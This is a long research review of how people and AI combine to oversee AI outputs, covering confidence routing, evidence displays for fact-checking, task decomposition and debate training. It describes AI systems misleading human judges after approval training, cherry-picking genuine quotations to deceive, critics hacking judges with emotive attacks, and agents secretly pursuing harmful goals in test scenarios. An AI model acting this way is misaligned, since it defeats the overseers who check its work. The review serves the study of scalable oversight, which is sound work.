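Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

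The losses may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each decision, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, the average effect of combining them was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure clearly differed from zero.

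The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). People may learn from feedback which explanations to believe. However, none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

Conversation may work better than one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the answers Chang and colleagues collected for ChatBench. People scored 55.5% alone and GPT-4o scored 71%, and the paper reports that people with GPT-4o did better than either alone. People also improved on questions the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, people who received fixed advice with explanations did worse than unaided people on every item the AI got wrong, and achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have produced.

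The advantage doesn't hold for every subject, since Chang and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. And when people working with the model do better on questions it fails alone, that doesn't prove they caught its mistakes, because a follow-up question or a different wording may have led the model to the right answer.

### Routing by confidence

Routing prevents people from following bad advice because it collects the people's and the AI's answers separately, then chooses between them. Xu and colleagues first used the tuning questions to convert each side's stated confidence into an estimated chance of being right. Their simplest rule used the AI's answer unless the AI's estimated chance fell below a threshold. Another rule also required the people's estimated chance to be high before using their answer.

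The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a net gain of four questions out of 952. One of these rules used the people's answer on 9 of the 85 questions that only the people got right, so it must have lost 5 that the AI had answered correctly. The study had almost no statistical power to detect such a small effect. Jain and colleagues had found a larger gain from routing, but only on fact-checking.

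The AI's confidence poorly predicted where people could help. It averaged 0.81 when the AI and the people were both right, 0.77 when only the AI was right, 0.65 when only the people were right and 0.52 when both were wrong. A rule that sends people the AI's least confident questions therefore sends them many that they can't answer either, and leaves the AI to answer most of the questions where people could have corrected it. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen after seeing the results, would have scored only 69.5%.

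Confidence was least useful on the three test sets for detecting deception, where it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But these sets contained 28 of the 85 questions that only the people got right, and Xu and colleagues see them as a promising area for future work.

Some of that potential gain may come from people's lucky guesses, which no rule could identify in advance. In SHADE-Arena, people read transcripts of an AI agent that might have been secretly pursuing a harmful goal, and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. Perfect routing would have added 21.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, more than on any other test set. But the AI was wrong on 42.2% of these yes-or-no questions, and a person who flipped a coin would be right on half of those, so perfect routing between the AI and the coin would add about 21.1 points.

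Shi and colleagues tried more kinds of routing on 3,957 safety-related questions. Perfect routing between people and Claude Sonnet would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure, calibration method and pair of human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI.

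An alternative to choosing one side is to pool several independent answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. The participants in Xu and colleagues' study may have added less partly because they were not experts.

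### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

Routing works better if people are good at the questions they receive. Xu and colleagues therefore tried two forms of assistance on 122 test questions drawn from those the AI was least confident about. In the first, people saw the AI's top two answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Majority answers improved less, from 43 questions right without help to 47 with it.

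People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the questions the AI answered correctly, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on the questions it got wrong, though the second increase could be chance. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the questions the AI answered correctly, although they were only 46 of the 122.

People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. But when the main answer was wrong, people did no worse than they had without help, so the result doesn't meet the stricter definition of over-reliance that Jain and colleagues use.

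Shi and colleagues found a clearer harm with a similar design. They showed people up to three answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, hoping people would recognise when its first choice was wrong. Instead, majority accuracy on questions Claude Sonnet had missed fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the AI's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on a test about deception and 16% on one about values. Picking from the list at random would have done better. The wrong answers may have come with more convincing explanations.

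### Splitting a question into subtasks

A person and an AI can also split the work on a single question. *AutoAnalysis* found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

In the second form of assistance that Xu and colleagues tried, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. A person had to answer any subtask where the AI's confidence was below 0.8. The AI then combined all the answers into a final answer. The table shows how many questions each method got right, based on majority answers. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

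| Low-confidence questions | People alone | Shown two answers | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual research (20) | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading, from QuALITY (16) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions (11) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Science, from GPQA (12) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception (17) | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Total (122) | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

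Subtasks worked best for factual research, where a question might require someone to find two dates and then a person connected with both. The AI passed nearly half of these subtasks to people, who could look up each fact separately. The result was better than either people or the AI alone, but only by two questions.

The improvement on reading questions is weak evidence about human judgement, because the AI passed people just 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score was the same as the AI's own. On GPQA, the AI was sometimes highly confident in every step and still wrong. People's unaided score on those questions may also be too high, because the correct answer was always the first option and people chose the first option more often than on other tests.

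Every answer about deception was wrong because GPT-5-mini had split up the wrong task. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. People could not correct this by answering their subtasks well. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to create subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

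Shi and colleagues later had the model explain why each subtask mattered to the original question. The method was designed to draw on human knowledge, but on a test of cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### Is the AI's accuracy a fair standard?

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it can be enough for a person and an AI together to be more accurate than the person alone, even if they are no more accurate than the AI. This applies when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a decision to the AI, or when the AI does not align with human values. But a person who has improved only by adopting the AI's answers does not provide a check on the AI.

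A person can check an AI's answer instead of combining it with their own, so that a disagreement prompts a closer look without having to change the answer. Someone less accurate than the AI can do this if they disagree with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. People can also help by rejecting an AI's false alarms, as reviewers working with CriticGPT did.

The three deception tests show how different this standard is. In Hidden Agenda, the question is whether an AI tutor is secretly trying to get a user to do something unsafe. In Web of Lies, it is whether an assistant is promoting a false answer. The counts below follow from the accuracies Xu and colleagues report.

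| | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy | People disagreed when the AI was wrong | People disagreed when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 7 of 11 (64%) | 6 of 49 (12%) |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | 7 of 11 (64%) | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | 14 of 27 (52%) | 24 of 37 (65%) |

In Web of Lies, people were eight points less accurate than the AI, and routing cases to unaided people did not raise accuracy. But an expert who rechecked the 19 cases where people and the AI disagreed would find 7 of the AI's 11 errors, compared with three or four in 19 random cases. In SHADE-Arena, people disagreed with the AI's right answers more often than with its wrong ones, so their disagreement didn't help identify its errors. The numbers are small, but they show that people can help find the AI's errors without raising accuracy, although people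 with low accuracy may not help at all.

A second AI could check the work instead of a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. If someone had always picked the right answer when either member of a pair gave it, pairing people with one of the models would have produced more right answers than pairing the two models.

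A person whose mistakes differ from the AI's must also do better than chance to be a useful check on it. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's. However, people did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators, so their answers on those images were no more useful as a check than coin flips.

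*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) addresses the objection that oversight needs independent checks, not necessarily human ones. It accepts that people also share blind spots, and argues that researchers have to measure whether a particular person is independent of a particular machine. It also warns that the way an organisation arranges a review can easily destroy that independence. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped more with the model's after they had seen its suggestions. Someone checking an AI should therefore record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, even on tasks where seeing it first would make them more accurate on average.

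## Should an assistant show evidence, reasoning or a verdict?

An AI fact-checker can show a judge its search results, quotations from them, its reasoning and its verdict, or only some of these. In most experiments, explanations and verdicts led people to accept more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In one large study, search results with selected quotations made people more accurate without leading them to accept more wrong answers, but the benefit disappeared as the judges gained practice.

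### Explanations and agreement

If bad reasoning is easy to recognise, explanations should help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. It notes that the AI alone did better still in all eight, so people could have improved just by following it more often rather than by catching its mistakes.

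Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions.

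On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its top answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong, explaining its top answer lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by five points on book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

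Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own. Explaining the two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low made people less likely to agree with it on those items, but no more accurate overall, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

### Explanations compared with source passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an explanation with showing them the source material behind it. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. For each claim, one group saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and another saw a short explanation ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right answer on 78% of the claims.

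| What people saw | Overall accuracy | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not reported |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | About 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both answers | About 69% | 73% | 56% | Not reported |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the split results. People were almost equally accurate overall with passages and with explanations, and they read explanations much faster. But people with explanations caught only 35% of ChatGPT's errors, fewer than people who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly increase that share, although people took the time to read them.

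Showing people explanations for both answers removed the harm but made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. People mostly chose the answer whose explanation sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could support the wrong answer with a convincing made-up fact. In one case, it ranked a baseball manager third on an all-time list when he was actually fifth.

When people who saw only an explanation overruled a wrong one, 41% of the time it was because the explanation contradicted itself. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those instead. If a newer model contradicts itself less, people without the passages would have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

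Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern when people checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. They gave 162 people the full article, three passages from it or an AI explanation. Each person judged 15 answers, and the researchers had planted errors in an average of 30% of them.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
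|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The calculated rows follow from the first two. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate but lowers accuracy, so if 30% of answers are wrong, then

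share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 30) / 60

With explanations, this is (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) / 60, or about 60%. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. Average confidence was almost identical in all three groups, so the judges' own ratings did not reflect this difference.

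This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers asked the explaining model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. The model still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. Explanations from a model asked to find mistakes might have done less harm.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when people see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

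Some people saw the AI's advice immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think first. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

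The designs more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because people did worse when the AI was right. They found the right ingredient on about 67% of those meals, compared with about 72% when they saw the AI's advice immediately (both figures are inferred from the averages).

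The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that giving an answer first works better than waiting. People also tended to prefer and trust the systems with which they corrected fewer of the AI's errors, so a company that chose a design by asking users which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

### A fact-checker shown in ten ways

Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI's work to show when people judge only the items the AI is unsure about. Their fact-checker, a version of Gemini, had learned from demonstrations by skilled human raters. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program made sure the quotations matched the search results word for word.

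The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. After they removed badly formatted reports, about 33 remained per sentence. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of reports that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. With 33 reports, a confidence of 0.62 or less means that at most 20 agreed.

The AI's answer was used whenever its confidence was above 0.62, and people judged the other 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Routing sentences this way therefore raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which may have slightly inflated the result, but routing at a range of other thresholds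 also beat the AI alone.

This was a form of sandwiching. Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that the recruited judges were worse at fact-checking than the AI, which was worse than experts.

Ten separate groups then judged sentences on which the AI had low confidence:

- One group had no AI help.
- One saw the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected.
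- Six saw different combinations of the evidence and reasoning, the verdict, and the confidence score.
- One saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts, like a debate with a single round.

Everyone could also search the web, and the displays carried a warning that the AI's information could be misleading. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for the displays with published figures.

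| What judges saw | Overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 69.3% or 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
| The same, with confidence added | Not reported | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
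| Reports for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Unaided judges' overall accuracy is 69.3% in the paper's main chart but 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The appendix figure is much closer to the 67.4% implied by the split results. Quotations therefore raised accuracy by either four or six points.

Quotations with search results were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). However, the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, and multiplying the *p*-value by nine, a strict correction for this, gives about 0.21, which is not significant. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other displays (the verdict with confidence and the opposing reports).

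The harm from verdicts is clearer. When the AI was wrong, judges who saw the verdict with the evidence and reasoning did much worse than unaided judges (*p* < 0.001). Those who saw the verdict with only a confidence score also did worse (*p* = 0.042). The drop was not statistically significant for those who saw the verdict alone. Showing opposing reports prevented this harm but didn't help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues note that the model had not learned to argue both sides, and that this display had twice as much text as the next longest.

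The AI's accuracy determines which display is best. If judges kept responding in the same way and the AI were right on a share *p* of the items, accuracy would be

quotations: 64.0 + 15.3*p*

quotations, reasoning and verdict: 45 + 41*p*

AI alone: 100*p*

Showing the judge only quotations would give the highest accuracy until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Between about 74% and 76%, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict would be best, and above that the AI would be more accurate without the judge. Someone aiming for the highest accuracy would therefore almost never have a reason to show the judge a verdict. These limits are rough, because judges would probably respond differently to a better AI, but they help explain why Jain and colleagues gained nothing by using different displays at different levels of AI confidence.

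Quotations also did not save time. Judges took longer with every display than without help, especially when they saw only search results.

### How much of the gain came from practice?

The study's best-known result is that routing with quotations reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unaided judges. The unaided judges took part in the first wave, while the wave with quotations was open to everyone who had taken part in earlier experiments. The judges who saw quotations therefore had more chance to practise, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to their high accuracy.

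A final wave tested practised judges with and without help at the same time. All figures below use the judges' majority vote on each of the 280 sentences.

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first wave | 89.3% |
| People with quotations, later wave | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, final wave | 90.3% |
| People with quotations, final wave | 90.5% |
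| People with quotations, reasoning and verdict, final wave | 89.3% |
| The same, with confidence added, final wave | 88.9% |

In the final wave, quotations improved routing by only 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences, compared with two points originally. Unaided people did one point better in that wave than in the first, which is equal to half the original gain. The remaining point does not isolate the effect of quotations, because the final wave had fewer votes per sentence (3.6 on average), which makes a majority vote less accurate.

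Comparing individual accuracy on the 280 sentences avoids the problem of different numbers of votes. Unaided judges' accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the final wave, a slightly larger increase than quotations had produced in the second wave. The judges behind the 91.3% result scored 75.1% individually, only one percentage point above unaided judges in the final wave.

The full display, which included the verdict and confidence, lowered practised judges' individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). These judges had more accuracy to lose by following the AI. The comparison with quotations suggests that a team supervising AI should retest its assistant as its judges improve, because an aid that helps beginners can become useless or harmful.

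The evidence is stronger for routing itself, where people judge only the low-confidence sentences. When practised people did this unaided, accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with the AI alone. On this task, routing and enough practice helped more reliably than any of the displays.

### Why quotations might work better

Irons and colleagues explain their results using older research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help people, but machines that recommend a decision can make them less attentive and less able to notice errors. People who see only quotations still have to decide what they mean, while people who see a verdict can finish the task by agreeing with it.

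Quotations can also help when the AI's conclusion is wrong, because an AI may find the right source and then misread it. In an example report published by Jain and colleagues, the AI's summary puts the vitamin C in strawberries at 58.8 mg per 100 grams, but one of its quoted sources gives a usual range of 5 to 50 mg. A judge who reads only the summary would miss the disagreement.

For the same reason, the fact that people were 64.0% accurate with quotations when the AI was wrong doesn't show that they can cope with bad evidence. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so some wrong verdicts may have come with good quotations.

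Search results alone did not help, so selecting the quotations seems to have mattered too. Judges who saw only the search results had to find the useful parts themselves, and may have missed them or given up.

Evidence doesn't always protect people from a wrong verdict once they have seen it. In Jain and colleagues' study, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations cut people's accuracy from 64% to about 45% when the AI was wrong. The results were more encouraging in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), where 208 people saw an AI's verdict and certainty on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of its uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

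Ready access to the evidence may have prevented harm from the explanations. Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. But people who were given explanations still opened all the documents less often, 55% to 57% of the time compared with 83% for people without them.

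Everyone in this study saw a verdict, so the study can't show whether hiding it would have helped. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than deciding whether the claim was true. The results suggest that an explanation adds little risk when people already have a verdict and can easily read the evidence, but the results don't show that the verdict itself is harmless.

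A display could show quotations first and the verdict only after the judge has answered. The meal experiment suggests this would reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it.

### If the evidence is chosen to mislead

A judge who never sees a verdict still depends on whoever selected the evidence. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, a separate search program selected the passages. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker selected its own quotations and had to cite each one in its reasoning, so its quotations may have favoured the wrong answer when it was wrong. On sentences the fact-checker got wrong, judges with quotations did no worse than unaided judges, but they could also see the other search results and search for themselves. The fact-checker had also learned to check claims honestly rather than to deceive.

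Checking that quotations are genuine would not stop a deceptive assistant from misleading people. The assistant could quote a real passage out of context, as the dishonest side did in the debate about Teena, or quote accurately from the few sources that support a false claim and leave out the rest.

An invented example shows how much the selection of evidence matters. Suppose each independent source supports a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. Three supporting quotations from randomly chosen sources would be 4³, or 64, times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A judge who started out 50% confident in the claim should become about 98% confident.

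Now suppose the assistant reads 20 sources and shows three supporting quotations whenever it can find them. It would almost always find three for a true claim, but it would also find three for a false claim 79% of the time. Three quotations are then only about 1.3 times (1/0.79) as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so they should raise the judge's confidence from 50% to 56%. A judge who didn't know how the assistant had chosen the quotations would be far too confident, even though every quotation was genuine.

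None of these experiments gave judges only quotations that an AI had chosen to mislead them, without an opposing case. A very small test in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) suggests that poor background information can do harm. Four language-technology researchers checked 20 claims with conflicting evidence. Reliable descriptions of the media sources made them more accurate, but descriptions that included AI-generated material tended to mislead them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providing sources made people less likely to over-rely on wrong answers, but adds that junk sources or broken links presumably would not.

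People may also judge evidence by superficial signs of quality. Warren and colleagues hid the sources of their documents, and some participants put more trust in documents that contained statistics. A deceptive assistant could exploit this by choosing passages full of numbers.

This kind of selection would be harder if a separate system searched for evidence, or if the judge had an independent record of everything the assistant read. In the invented example, a judge who learned that only three of the 20 sources supported the claim should conclude that it was almost certainly false.

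## Does assistance still work when models are trained to win approval?

An assistant can learn to choose misleading evidence without anyone intending it, because training on people's approval reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including persuasive mistakes. Nearly all the experiments so far measured uplift on models that did not change in response to the judgements, so the uplift may not last once those judgements become a training reward.

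Few studies have tested this. In the best-known one, people accepted more wrong answers after researchers trained a model to win approval, but flaws in the set-up make the result hard to apply to ordinary training. In debate experiments, giving the model an opponent during training has helped, although the opponents also learned to mislead the judge. All the judges in those experiments were AI models.

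### Why uplift can shrink during training

Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake, clumsy and persuasive, and nine in ten are clumsy. An unaided judge catches 50% of the clumsy mistakes and 20% of the persuasive ones. With assistance, the judge catches 80% of the clumsy mistakes and still 20% of the persuasive ones. Now suppose the model is trained using the assisted judge's verdicts as the reward, and each round makes a kind of mistake more or less common in proportion to how often that judge accepts it.

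| Rounds of training | Share of mistakes that are persuasive | Caught with assistance | Caught without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 74% | 47% |
| 1 | 31% | 62% | 41% |
| 2 | 64% | 42% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 24% |

The judge is as good at catching each kind of mistake as it was before training, but most of the remaining mistakes are the kind the judge misses. A researcher who tested the assistance before training would report an uplift of 27 points on wrong answers, but after three rounds of training the uplift is less than four points.

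The example leaves out correct answers, which judges usually accept more often than wrong ones. Training should therefore make correct answers more common too, provided the model can find them. If it can't, it can win more approval only by becoming more persuasive.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that selected for approval without any training. A model made up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming problems, and the researchers kept the attempt that an AI judge rated highest. With more attempts to choose from, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. When the judge also read a critic's comments, this effect disappeared and accuracy rose.

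### People judging a model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people without AI assistance judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer to a QuALITY question and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check a program from APPS, a test of difficult programming problems, and could write and run their own tests.

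Having people supply the reward during training would have taken too long, so the researchers used substitutes. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, which predict human ratings. One was trained on judgements of arguments about the stories, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a trial wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

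| | QuALITY, story judgements | QuALITY, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people accepted up to 24.1 percentage points more of their wrong answers on QuALITY and 18.3 points more on APPS. The first row compares the two versions of each model on questions that both got wrong, so a change in which questions the models missed can't explain the increase. People did not try less hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY with both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

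After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote, but it passed 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, even though it failed the judge's first test.

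Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

### The cut stories

How far this applies to ordinary training is in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the model they trained with the original code gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the QuALITY questions. The code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question.

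The reward model had even less information, since it was given the question, the two options and the model's argument but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Training was therefore unlikely to make the model more accurate, and it strongly rewarded the model for becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to 50%. They then cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the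 cut stories.

They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure how often people accept the repaired model's wrong answers, which is what matters most for oversight. A model that is right 72% of the time can still be more persuasive than before when it is wrong. In the invented example, too, training could make mistakes rarer but the remaining ones harder to catch.

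The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, and the model could write only 384 tokens of code. The output limit may have favoured dense programs, which are hard for people to check. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming.

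In reply, the original team said they had left the story out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They added that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, although the largest AI companies may be able to avoid it. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people could disagree about where to draw the line. Chandna and colleagues respond that the paper never mentioned these features, and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

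The human results are undisputed. Readers who had the story in front of them but little time accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained with a reward that could not detect correctness. The critique undermines the claim that standard training has this effect, at least for models of this size. It doesn't dispute the general danger, and Chandna and colleagues note that real products optimised for users' approval have already become misleading.

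Neither team tested whether assistance would have protected the judges. It is also unreported whether training on judgements made with CriticGPT's critiques produces a better model.

### Training with an opponent

The original proposal for debate was a training method that rewards each debater for winning. But the experiments in which more persuasive debaters helped AI judges did not train the debaters.

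In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of a model to win debates against each other about QuALITY stories, using an AI judge's preferences. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), this raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. But the researchers assigned the answers, and half the time a debater had to defend the wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can benefit when debaters are trained to win, but it can't show whether a model trained this way would choose to defend the right answer.

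Two experiments in 2026 let the model choose its own answer. Both used mathematics problems, where researchers can check the final answers without using them in training. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. The first copy received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic did when the judge rejected it.

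In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate during training. With a weak judge, final accuracy was higher than when the model trained without a critic, but lower than when it trained on the correct answers.

The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate, in strong and emotive language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the other side could no longer reply. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than by being right.

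Solutions could keep improving because the reward depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, most of its verdicts on correct work are wrong, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted. A developer who wants only the finished model's solutions might tolerate this, but someone who needs the judge's verdicts to decide whether a particular answer is safe could not.

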